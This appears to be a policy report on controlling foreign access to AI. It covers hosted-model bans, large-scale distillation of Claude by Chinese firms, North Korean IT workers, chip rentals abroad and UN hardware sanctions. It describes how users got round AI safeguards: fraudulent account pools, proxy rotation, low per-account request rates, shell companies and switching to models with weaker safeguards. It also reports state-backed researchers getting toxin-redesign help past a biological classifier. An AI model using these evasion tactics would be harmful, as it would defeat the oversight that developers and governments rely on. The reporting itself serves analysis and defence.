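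BIS itself had said that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which the industry had relied. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked that power. Lutnick had also applied a rule about military intelligence agencies in particular countries to every foreigner. Mayer Brown considered the intelligence risk plausible but found no precedent for applying the rule so broadly.

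The government's best reply may be distillation. If a foreign company can rebuild much of a model from its answers, then access to the answers is a little like access to the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from ordinary finished software to something like its source code, yet BIS doesn't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export. The comparison is good for a person who asks a few questions but weaker for a company that collects millions of answers to train a competing model, so the distillation argument would support a control on bulk use much better than a ban on all use.

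No court settled the matter. Legion sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers, but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. But the developer's servers are a chokepoint for a hosted model, and Anthropic closed it within hours. There was no way to separate one user from another. Closing a chokepoint on allies also gives them a reason to stop depending on it. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares the order with American control of GPS. Washington's ability to switch GPS off led Europe to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

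### North Korean workers and hackers

North Koreans have used hosted models despite the bans. The best-documented users are IT workers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. The FBI estimates that these workers earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the country's weapons programmes.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) breaks down what these workers did with Claude. About 61 percent of their activity was work on the visible parts of websites and apps, 26 percent was general programming, 10 percent was preparation for job interviews and 3 percent was work on servers. Roughly 80 percent of their use was consistent with already having a job. They also used Claude to invent career histories, write to colleagues and understand office small talk. In one of Anthropic's simulated examples of their prompts, a worker asks what a colleague meant by a remark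 about the season's first picnic.

Anthropic concluded that these workers seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without AI's help. North Korea once had to train such people for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send, and Anthropic thinks AI has removed that limit. Anthropic may be overstating the workers' dependence on AI, because the most skilled would need less help and leave fewer traces. Even so, its findings suggest that a ban could hurt North Korea if it held, since workers who depend on a model for everyday tasks would struggle to keep their jobs without one.

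Anthropic was able to enforce the ban only after public reporting on the scheme led it to the accounts. It then found more through information it shared privately with partners. A location check alone would probably have missed many of the workers, since North Korea posts them abroad and proxies can disguise where they are. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and improved its tools for comparing new accounts with known signs of North Korean activity.

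A group of North Korean hackers that poses as recruiters and sends programmers job tests containing malicious software had less success using Claude. On 22 October 2024 it opened four Claude accounts, using internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already linked to North Korea. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of the accounts immediately, and the hackers abandoned the others without sending a prompt. The ban stopped the group from using Claude, but it still developed new malware and compromised more than 140 victims, perhaps using another company's model or none at all.

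### Distillation by Chinese developers

Chinese AI companies have used hosted models on a much larger scale, for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this legitimately, but Anthropic objects to rivals covertly using fake accounts to copy abilities that would take far more time and computing power to develop independently. The most valuable material is a model's reasoning, the steps it works through before answering. Users see only a summary of Claude's reasoning, but several companies found ways to extract more.

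Since an initial disclosure in February 2026, Anthropic has attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It published these counts for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
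| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges. At its peak Alibaba made nearly 3 million in a day, or around 850 per account. That is one every 100 seconds, day and night, which no human customer would keep up. Xiaomi's accounts averaged only about 13 exchanges a day, which could easily pass for ordinary use. A company can therefore make itself harder to notice by making fewer requests from each account, but it then needs many more accounts to collect the same number of exchanges.

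When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies were using the same proxy services. Anthropic says Alibaba used the responses it received to help train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen models.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model, but in one ten-day period the company sent almost 300,000 of their requests to Anthropic and showed them Claude's answers. It also saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

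Closing accounts can't fully solve the problem, because Anthropic can't take back a transcript once someone has sold it. Of the other two companies, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a shell company that sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese ones, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax wanted to harvest the conversations.

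Anthropic competes with all seven companies, and its attributions, which it describes as high-confidence, rest largely on its own records. The counts don't measure how much any Chinese model improved, and the Moonshot and DeepSeek totals may include requests forwarded mainly to serve customers. Anthropic's own experiments suggest the gains could be large, since it found that distillation can substantially improve a model with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

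### What closing accounts can achieve

Account bans do limit how widely a country can use a foreign model. Moonshot's relay carried about 30,000 requests a day, which is tiny for a country of China's size. A government or company can't build a dependable national service on stolen keys and accounts that could stop working at any time. But distillation needs far less access than a national service does, and Alibaba alone got 151 million exchanges through.

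Users who need only a little help are harder to stop. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had military uses. In two earlier cases, Claude helped researchers in state-backed programmes redesign toxins. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of this work through because it was designed to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned the researchers in May 2026 for evading its regional restrictions, but by then they had already received the help.

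Monitoring can be more useful than the ban that follows it. Because Moonshot and DeepSeek were forwarding requests, Anthropic saw material from people who did not know they were using an American model. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, wanted an analysis of one person's movements from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. Another was working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry and exposed working logins to a government database. Cutting off access ends this monitoring, just as cutting North Korea's internet connection would stop outsiders from observing its traffic.

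Developers do better when they approve customers one by one than when they try to exclude bad ones from a service open to everyone. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which only vetted organisations can use. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in an attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it. Strong safeguards can also help protect a public model. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up, then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards it thought were weaker.

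A target state can therefore usually get whatever the least guarded good model offers. Developers may be able to keep their models' newest abilities from it for a time, but only by also withholding them from most of their paying customers, including those in allied countries.

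## Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that loses its Claude accounts can still train and run its own models if it has enough chips. US law stops it from buying Nvidia's best ones, but until November 2026 it could legally rent them in data centres almost anywhere outside China.

### How a rental works

The owner of the chips installs them in a data centre and pays for electricity, cooling and repairs. The tenant rents them by the hour or signs a contract for several years. Only data crosses the border, because the tenant's engineers log in from their own offices, upload code and training data, run the job and download the results, which may include a new model's weights.

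Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, considers chips rented abroad more than enough for training the most advanced models, for intelligence analysis and for most commercial AI. They are less suited to autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions, which can't rely on a link to a distant data centre.

One of the best-documented renters is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and science. It uses about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, and a company in Jakarta operates them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* describes how the Journal traced the chips' route. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, which sold 32 racks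 of them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for around $100 million. Inspur, a Chinese firm that Washington had blacklisted over alleged work on military supercomputers, owned a third of Aivres's parent company.

Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, made a much bigger deal in December 2025. Tan reports that it agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. That is $80,000 per chip, nearly twice what Indosat paid, though Tencent's price presumably includes running costs. The chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, or two-thirds of what the AI Diffusion Framework would have allowed a middle-tier country.

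Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, although Tan doesn't establish how many got it.

Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity on five- to seven-year contracts. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the big Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*. The firm published this forecast about two weeks after Washington restricted such rentals, so it apparently doesn't expect the restrictions to stop the growth.

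### Why renting was legal

US export law covers three kinds of movement: exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Aivres sold its racks to Indosat, an Indonesian company that took delivery in Indonesia, and the sale needed no licence at the time. INF Tech received no chips, and BIS had said in earlier advisory opinions that using software remotely isn't an export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 doesn't explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

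BIS could intervene indirectly in third-country data centres by attaching conditions to the export of the chips, including conditions on whom the buyer could rent them to. Tan says that BIS had not historically used this power, probably because officials didn't yet see renting as an imminent threat.

Data centres inside the United States are much harder for BIS to regulate. If an American cloud company or the American subsidiary of a foreign firm buys Nvidia chips and installs them in Virginia, nobody has exported anything. A Chinese customer can then rent the chips and use them remotely from Beijing.

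About 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States, according to a Center for Technology and Statecraft report that Rogelberg describes. ByteDance accounts for most of that, and the report projects that the company will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026. The estimate is very rough, ranging from 10,000 to 200,000. Some of those chips may also be unrelated to Chinese AI development, because ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent of TikTok's American business.

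Chinese companies probably prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

### The November 2026 rule

In August 2026, a US agency began mapping how Chinese AI firms rent Nvidia chips overseas. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the review to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that drew attention to the practice. Three months later, the government restricted rentals in third countries amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China.

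*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, controls the chips, so it didn't need a new law. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will use advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. A data centre that takes on such customers after buying the chips needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale.

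Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, the score US regulators give to chips. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. INF Tech's chips total about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's about 45 times. But a tenant just below the threshold, running 760 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed for a year, could still perform nearly 10²⁵ operations, about what CSIS estimates it took to train GPT-4.

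The rule adds up the compute in "linked data centers", sites networked to work as a unified whole, to stop companies from splitting a large rental into small ones. It may not cover a tenant who rents from several unconnected operators. But a company would need about 45 unconnected data centres to assemble Tencent's 15,000 chips this way, and chips that far apart are poorly suited to training one large model. Splitting works better for inference, because separate copies of a model don't need to communicate.

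The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. This could matter a great deal for ByteDance, whose apps depend on them. A company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model, so the operator would have to know what its tenant was running. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor customers' work, partly for privacy, although Tan notes that they have the technical ability.

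Data centres that already had Chinese tenants above the threshold must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule could end most of these rentals or leave many in place. Countries that tolerate evasion also risk penalties, which could include import restrictions and new licence rules, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be contested, which gives operators another reason to challenge the rule.

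### The Remote Access Security Act

None of this applies to data centres in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate those too, by extending the 2018 export control law to cover foreigners who use controlled items over a network. According to BillTrack50's *Remote Access Security Act*, the access must pose a serious national security risk, and it can be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. BIS could impose civil or criminal penalties on companies that broke its rules, wherever they were based.

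The bill would give BIS a power but not require the agency to use it. Tan thinks even an unused power could help Washington bargain with Beijing.

An earlier version of the bill passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current one in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two senators from each party had introduced a companion bill a month earlier. Neither bill has left the Senate Banking Committee, and both will lapse if they don't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

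IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a more modest proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026. The bill would allow and encourage cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, but not require it. It would help providers that already want to act, but do little about those that would rather not look for misuse.

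Tan argued in May that Congress should deal with foreign and American data centres together, because restricting only the foreign ones would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States. The November rule restricted only foreign data centres. Whether Chinese companies move to American data centres will depend partly on how much they mind American surveillance.

### Who is the tenant?

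A control on chip rentals, like a ban on a hosted model, requires someone to identify the customer. The new rule makes data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership. But a shell company can hide its owner, and an operator may rent its chips to a reseller and never deal with the final user.

Checking who the customers are is easier for large chip rentals than for hosted models. An operator with 15,000 chips to rent may have only a handful of customers. A customer signing a billion-dollar contract must also prove it can pay, and a newly registered company with no products and no known owner should make the operator suspicious. But the operator may not want to know, because it earns money from the customer, and Congress's audit office has found that BIS is already overstretched by its checks on physical chips.

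Banning all foreign tenants would remove the need to identify Chinese ones, but cloud companies would lose their legitimate foreign customers, much as the June 2026 order cut Anthropic off from its own. Tan suggests narrower measures: strict identity checks for companies on the US blacklist and their affiliates, audits of any tenant renting more than a certain amount of compute, and licence requirements only for clusters large enough to train a leading model.

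### The arguments for and against

Supporters of controls argue that a ban on selling chips to China makes little sense if Chinese companies can log in and use the same chips. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, unintentionally strengthened their case when he testified to the Senate on 3 December. He was defending renting, which he called "a feature of the last policy", but Rogelberg quotes him as saying there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them.

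Renting also weakens the American bargaining position. Washington has used its power over chip licences to keep China exporting rare earths, but Beijing has less reason to make concessions for H200s when Chinese companies can rent better chips in Malaysia.

Opponents reply that rentals let American intelligence agencies see how Chinese AI is developing. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from US cloud providers. That is a good argument for letting Chinese companies rent from American providers, but a much weaker one for letting them rent from Indonesian or Japanese providers. The November rule still allows Chinese companies to rent chips in US data centres, where this intelligence should be easiest to collect. BIS's lack of authority over those data centres explains this better than a plan to spy on the companies.

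A second worry is that China might retaliate. In 2025, the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned Chinese subsidiaries. China responded to this and to American tariffs by imposing sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year. China could cause serious harm if it restricted exports again, because it makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need.

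Washington may also be able to use cloud controls to full effect only once. If it cuts off rented compute early, Chinese companies can switch to domestic chips before the cutoff matters most. If it waits until Chinese AI is more threatening, a sudden cutoff would leave them little time to adapt, but they could keep training on American chips until then and would keep any models they had trained.

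American companies could also lose business if foreign data centres find the checks too burdensome and buy Chinese chips instead. That risk is fairly low for now because, as Tan notes, Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export.

Critics also doubt that individual rentals matter much. Tan says INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The chips couldn't match the largest training runs, but at 40 percent of peak speed they could match GPT-4's in about two months. INF Tech could therefore train a capable model of its own.

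### North Korea

North Korea is a different problem because it could benefit from even a very small rental. US sanctions already forbid American companies from providing services to it, so the main difficulty is recognising a North Korean customer.

Data Center Dynamics reports that Hyuk Kim, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, warned in an analysis for 38 North that North Korea could use shell companies and trusted intermediaries to rent cloud computing for military AI. Kim urged governments to work with cloud providers to prevent this. He pointed to published North Korean research, including a 2022 study of genetic algorithms for nuclear reactors and a war game that used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. One paper had a co-author associated with China Unicom, which provides one of North Korea's two internet links.

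These papers show North Korean interest in AI with military uses, but they don't show that anyone rented chips for it. Kim didn't accuse any cloud provider of serving North Korea. The closest evidence is Trend Micro's finding that North Korean hackers rent ordinary servers abroad, which suggests that North Korea could get a cloud account but doesn't show that it has rented AI chips.

A small North Korean rental would be much harder to spot than Tencent's. A machine with eight H100s reaches about 1 percent of the November rule's threshold. Even at an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, it would cost about $29,000 a month, which North Korea could easily afford from its IT workers' earnings. A front company in Malaysia would look like any of the thousands of ordinary start-ups that rent machines of this size, and if one provider closed its account, the company could try another.

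Renting chips would also let North Koreans avoid the monitoring that comes with a hosted model. They could run an open-weight model on the rented machine, and the model's developer would not see their questions. The cloud provider could inspect the machine, but most providers say they don't. North Korean officials might still hesitate to put weapons research on a foreign provider's computer, since a provider that became suspicious could copy the files before closing the account.

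They could also rent from a Chinese company, where American investigators have much less access. To address this, BIS's January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China requires exporters to list any intended remote users from eight places, including North Korea, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. A front company registered in China would presumably appear on that list as Chinese.

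## Banning hardware sales to North Korea

A government that wants dependable AI needs its own hardware, because the owner of a rented machine can inspect it or switch it off. Selling that hardware to North Korea is almost always illegal. The UN ban on North Korea covers a second-hand gaming computer as well as a rack of Nvidia's best processors, while US chip controls on China apply only above a certain level of performance.

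### What the ban covers

The Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 2397 in December 2017, after North Korea tested a long-range missile. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017), the resolution requires every member state to ban the supply, sale or transfer to North Korea of "all industrial machinery (HS codes 84 and 85)".

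The codes come from the Harmonized System, the numbered list of goods that customs services use worldwide. Chapter 84 includes computers, servers and graphics cards, and chapter 85 includes individual chips, phones and network equipment. The UN's investigators took the ban to cover both chapters in full, though a trader could perhaps argue that a laptop isn't "industrial".

The ban applies to goods from any country. Each government must stop its nationals from supplying the banned goods and keep shipments of them off its territory, ships, aircraft, railways and vehicles. According to a fact sheet carried by China Review News, the machinery, equipment and vehicles that the resolution banned made up about 30 percent of North Korea's imports in 2016 and were worth nearly $1.2 billion. The fact sheet also mentions exemptions for passenger aircraft parts and to protect humanitarian aid and the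 work of embassies.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321* (2016) restricts the transfer of knowledge by telling governments to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with anyone North Korea officially sponsors, apart from medical exchanges. The Council's sanctions committee can exempt projects in nuclear science, aerospace or advanced manufacturing. In any other subject, which would normally include AI, a government can exempt a project itself if it decides the work won't help North Korea's nuclear or missile programmes and notifies the committee beforehand. So China or Russia could lawfully approve a joint AI project without the committee's consent.

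The same resolution stresses that governments must inspect cargo going to or from North Korea by road and rail, and it counts travellers' luggage as cargo. Both points matter for chips, which are small and valuable.

American rules are even stricter, as Rathbone and Jeydel note in *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, & 2375*. A seller needs a US licence to send North Korea almost any American product except food and medicine. The requirement also covers many foreign products with American components. The sanctions rest partly on a declaration of national emergency, which the Trump administration extended on 25 June 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, June 30, 2026*.

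### Who enforces it

The UN has no customs officers, so each government has to enforce the ban at its own borders and on its own companies. The sanctions committee oversees the governments' enforcement. From 2009, a panel of independent experts helped the committee by questioning governments, tracing ships and components, and publicly naming violators. The committee then discussed the panel's recommendations (UN Security Council, 2016).

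The panel needed the UN Security Council to renew its mandate every year, as the Council did in *Resolution 2407* (2018). Russia, which by then was using North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed a month later. The bans themselves have no end date, so they still bind every UN member, including Russia.

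The panel had always been vulnerable to political pressure, and in 2018 American diplomats accused Russia of pushing it to change a report. But it could ask any government about a particular shipment, and its findings were hard to dismiss as American propaganda because it included Chinese and Russian experts.

In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Russia can't veto its reports, but the team has no authority to demand answers from Russia or China. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military trade between Russia and North Korea and found that Russia had supplied air defence and jamming equipment, along with more than a million barrels of refined oil, about twice the UN's annual limit. The second, in October 2025, covered hacking and IT workers and put North Korea's cryptocurrency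 thefts at about $1.65 billion in the first nine months of that year. Neither report focused on computing hardware, and outsiders know much less about North Korea's chip imports than about its oil imports.

Governments still act on their own. Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, and a US memorandum cited the seizures as part of an American effort to strengthen Cambodian enforcement (Kim, 2026, *Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, US says*). In October 2026 the EU sanctioned North Koreans and Russian entities over Pyongyang's weapons programmes (Reddy, 2026, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*). A month later it created an office to coordinate its sanctions and stop people from evading them (Sokolin, 2026, *EU establishes new sanctions office targeting Russia, North Korea*).

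These measures can catch a ship that calls at a cooperative port or a company that needs a European bank, but a lorry can cross the Yalu River from the Chinese city of Dandong to Sinuiju without using either. China's trade with North Korea reached $325.8 million in April 2026, the highest monthly figure in eight years, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, June 16, 2026* (2026). A million dollars' worth of chips would be about 0.3 percent of that month's trade. Only Chinese customs officers are in a position to look for such a shipment, so finding it would depend on their willingness to do so.

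### How goods get in

The best overall picture of North Korean smuggling comes from twelve years of the expert panel's reports. In *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks*, Mallory, Geneson and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, used these reports to map the people, companies, ships and aircraft involved. They found evasion in close to 140 countries, and China and Russia accounted for just over half of the activity that the UN detected between 2010 and 2022. The true Chinese and Russian share could be higher, because the panel depended on governments' cooperation.

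North Korea relies on a network abroad of diplomats, intelligence officers, trade representatives, ordinary workers and foreigners who help them. Some earn money, while others move it, buy restricted goods or arrange transport. This division of labour makes the network hard to break up, because arresting a buyer in one country leaves bankers and shippers elsewhere free to work with another buyer.

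Mallory and colleagues also calculated which members governments should have targeted to disrupt the network most. Authorities had sanctioned fewer than a third of the best targets in procurement and transport, and almost two-fifths of those among the businesses that earn money. The researchers thought governments might have needed to sanction nearly 100 more. This suggests enforcement could be much tighter, but the calculation applies to the network as it stood, and North Korea would presumably replace some of what it lost.

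In 2017 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE admitted breaking US export controls, and the Commerce Department found that it had made 283 shipments to North Korea of goods including routers, microprocessors and servers. Although ZTE was large and well known, investigators found the shipments only after they began looking into its much bigger business in Iran.

The other case is Pan Systems Pyongyang, a network that Mallory and colleagues single out for dismantling. It sold military radios abroad through Glocom, a front company in Malaysia. UN experts found that it bought components and sold the radios through agents and front companies, mostly in China and Malaysia. Such a network could probably also buy graphics cards, which are much easier to find than parts for military radios.

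Phones give a rough idea of how much electronic hardware still reaches North Korea. Yoon Hoonhee, a researcher at the Korea Institute for National Unification, notes that North Korea's own phone models still use Chinese parts (Yoon, 2025, *North Korea's National Cyber–AI Strategy under Kim Jong-un*). Phone subscriptions there rose from 5.5 million in 2021 to about 7.3 million in 2025. The two figures come from different organisations, so the increase is approximate, but the ban on chapter 85 has clearly not stopped a large flow of phones or phone parts. Chinese officials may care less about phones than about AI servers, but the phones show that electronics get across the border when nobody tries hard to stop them.

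Money is probably not North Korea's main obstacle to buying chips. *US moves to disrupt North Korean crypto theft* (Reddy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Justice Department obtained court permission to seize more than $1.2 billion that it says North Korean hackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. At the price Indosat paid for the racks that INF Tech uses, that sum would buy more than 27,000 Blackwell chips. But North Korea has other uses for the money, few suppliers would risk selling it thousands of chips, and each extra intermediary would be another person who might reveal the deal. It could easily afford a few dozen chips, even at several times the market price.

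Small quantities are also easier to smuggle. One H100 on a plug-in card fits in hand luggage, and a machine with eight of them weighs about 130 kilograms, so a van could carry it. A shipment of several thousand would need many lorries, a warehouse and a data centre at the other end.

### What North Korean researchers publish

North Korea has supported AI research since the 1990s. It founded a government AI institute in 2013, and many of its universities have introduced AI courses since 2018, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, a 2024 study by Hyuk Kim. One company advertises phones that recognise faces and speech. Another sells surveillance cameras that use neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) and says it has partners in more than 20 countries.

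Published papers suggest that North Korea remains far behind in AI. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* searched an international database for about 800 AI-related terms and found 161 papers with North Korean authors from 2017 to 2023. That ranked the country 145th out of 160, near Togo. China had about 860,000 papers. Some of the search terms describe general statistical methods, so not every paper was about AI. But the database leaves out North Korea's own journals, and the military presumably keeps its most sensitive work secret.

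Chinese researchers took part in about 70 of the papers. Kim counted 45 participating foreign universities and institutes, including several Chinese universities that the United States had blacklisted for links to the Chinese military. The North Korean researchers came mainly from Kim Il Sung University, Kim Chaek University of Technology and the National Academy of Science.

It is often hard to tell whether a joint paper broke the rules. In 2017, North Korean and Chinese scientists and a scholar at the University of Detroit Mercy published a method for controlling electric motors in industrial robots. Such motors can also be used in drones. But the four authors had published a similar paper in 2016 with some of the same funding, so the work may have been finished before the Council restricted cooperation. That seems less likely for a 2019 paper on reading printed Chinese characters, by two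 researchers in Pyongyang and one at George Mason University's campus in South Korea.

Yoon gives a more recent view from inside the country, listing 19 papers on AI and computer networks from the January 2025 issues of three North Korean computing journals. Their topics include recognizing Korean speech, finding faces in images, tracing heart arteries in medical scans and forecasting dust pollution. The researchers use standard methods such as YOLO, which finds objects in pictures, and generative adversarial networks, which can sharpen or create images. Most papers are only a page or two long, so their quality is hard to judge.

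Yoon takes these methods as evidence that North Korean researchers follow international trends. They do, but the original versions of YOLO and generative adversarial networks date from 2015 and 2014, and a researcher can train small versions of either on one gaming graphics card. Nothing in her list resembles the training of a large language model. She identifies shortages of data, electricity and hardware as the main limits. The government causes part of the data shortage by keeping its people off the internet, which deprives its researchers of the text and images people post there.

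Some of the research has an obvious military use. In the artillery war game that Kim found, researchers rewarded the program for winning, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy and for how long it survived. This suggests they were interested in real battlefield tactics, although the paper doesn't show that any army unit used the program.

### The chips behind the papers

South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), which is attached to the country's intelligence service, reported on North Korea's AI research in November 2025. According to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025), the report found that North Korean researchers had developed face recognition, object tracking and speech programs for settings with little power or data. The researchers had run some recent experiments on an Nvidia graphics card, which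 Particle.news' *North Korea Using Sanctioned NVIDIA GPUs to Accelerate AI for Cyber Operations* identifies as a GeForce RTX 2700.

Nvidia never sold an RTX 2700. The name is most likely a typo for the RTX 2070, a gaming card released in October 2018 with roughly a sixteenth of an H100's peak speed. Nvidia sold no GeForce RTX cards of any model until September 2018, nine months after Resolution 2397, so the card must have entered North Korea in breach of the ban, unless the researchers used it abroad or over a network.

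A follow-up report in June 2026 found that North Korea was using older Nvidia cards and chips from Qualcomm, an American company best known for phone processors, for military, surveillance and hacking purposes (Ground News, *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities*). INSS concluded that the country could make some progress without advanced AI infrastructure. That seems right for cameras and drones, which need only small programs that run on cheap chips. But the use of these chips is weak evidence about whether North Korea could train a strong general model or run one for many users.

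There seems to be no public evidence of a large cluster of modern AI chips in North Korea, but this does not prove that the country has none. Researchers name their equipment in papers when they have no reason to hide it, and a secret laboratory with a few smuggled H100s would probably not publish.

### Claims about weapons

State media make much larger claims. In May 2026 they reported that Kim Jong Un had watched a test of cruise missiles with AI guidance and a range of 100 kilometres, enough to reach Seoul. Analysts quoted in Reuters' *N. Korea Tests AI-guided Missiles and Artillery Rockets for Modern Warfare* (2026) thought "AI guidance" meant software that recognises a target as the missile approaches. Hong Min, of the Korea Institute for National Unification, said the missiles probably combined target recognition with an existing guidance system, and that nobody could judge the technology's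 sophistication from the announcement.

Foreign analysts have the same difficulty with drones. Bruce Bennett, a RAND analyst quoted in Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*, said it was unclear how far AI rather than people had flown the drones in an earlier test. Footage of a drone hitting a target looks the same either way. In early 2026 the ruling party announced that every branch of the armed forces would adopt AI, according to QOSHE's *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026). Yoon reports that the government planned to raise science spending by 9.5 percent in 2024 and 9 percent in 2025, more than twice the growth in total spending. The announcement and the budget are good evidence of what the leadership wants, but they don't show what the armed forces can do.

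The IT workers' use of foreign models is much better confirmed. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes a worker who, during a video interview for a job at an AI company, copied the interviewer's words into a language model and read out the answers. About 20 other companies offering AI work showed interest in the same worker that day. Some of these workers have their superiors' permission to steal their employers' technology. The skills they learn on the job could be just as valuable, and a hardware ban does not stop them from learning. North Korea is reportedly setting up AI research units, including one called Research Center 227, near the universities that train its hackers, and returning workers could pass on what they have learned there.

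### The nuclear comparison

North Korea has already built nuclear weapons, even though most of the world tried to deny it the technology. In June 2026 Kim Jong Un visited a new uranium enrichment plant, and state media claimed that the country's capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. Davenport (2026), in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, reports that the published pictures fit a building UN nuclear inspectors had been tracking at the Yongbyon complex. She cites an estimate of about 60 warheads.

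Sanctions didn't prevent North Korea from building nuclear weapons. They almost certainly made the programme more expensive, because North Korea had to work through front companies, pay intermediaries and build equipment it might otherwise have bought. They probably delayed it too, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how fast it would have gone in an open market. A government that accepted those costs for nuclear weapons is unlikely to give up on AI just because smuggled chips cost three times the normal price.

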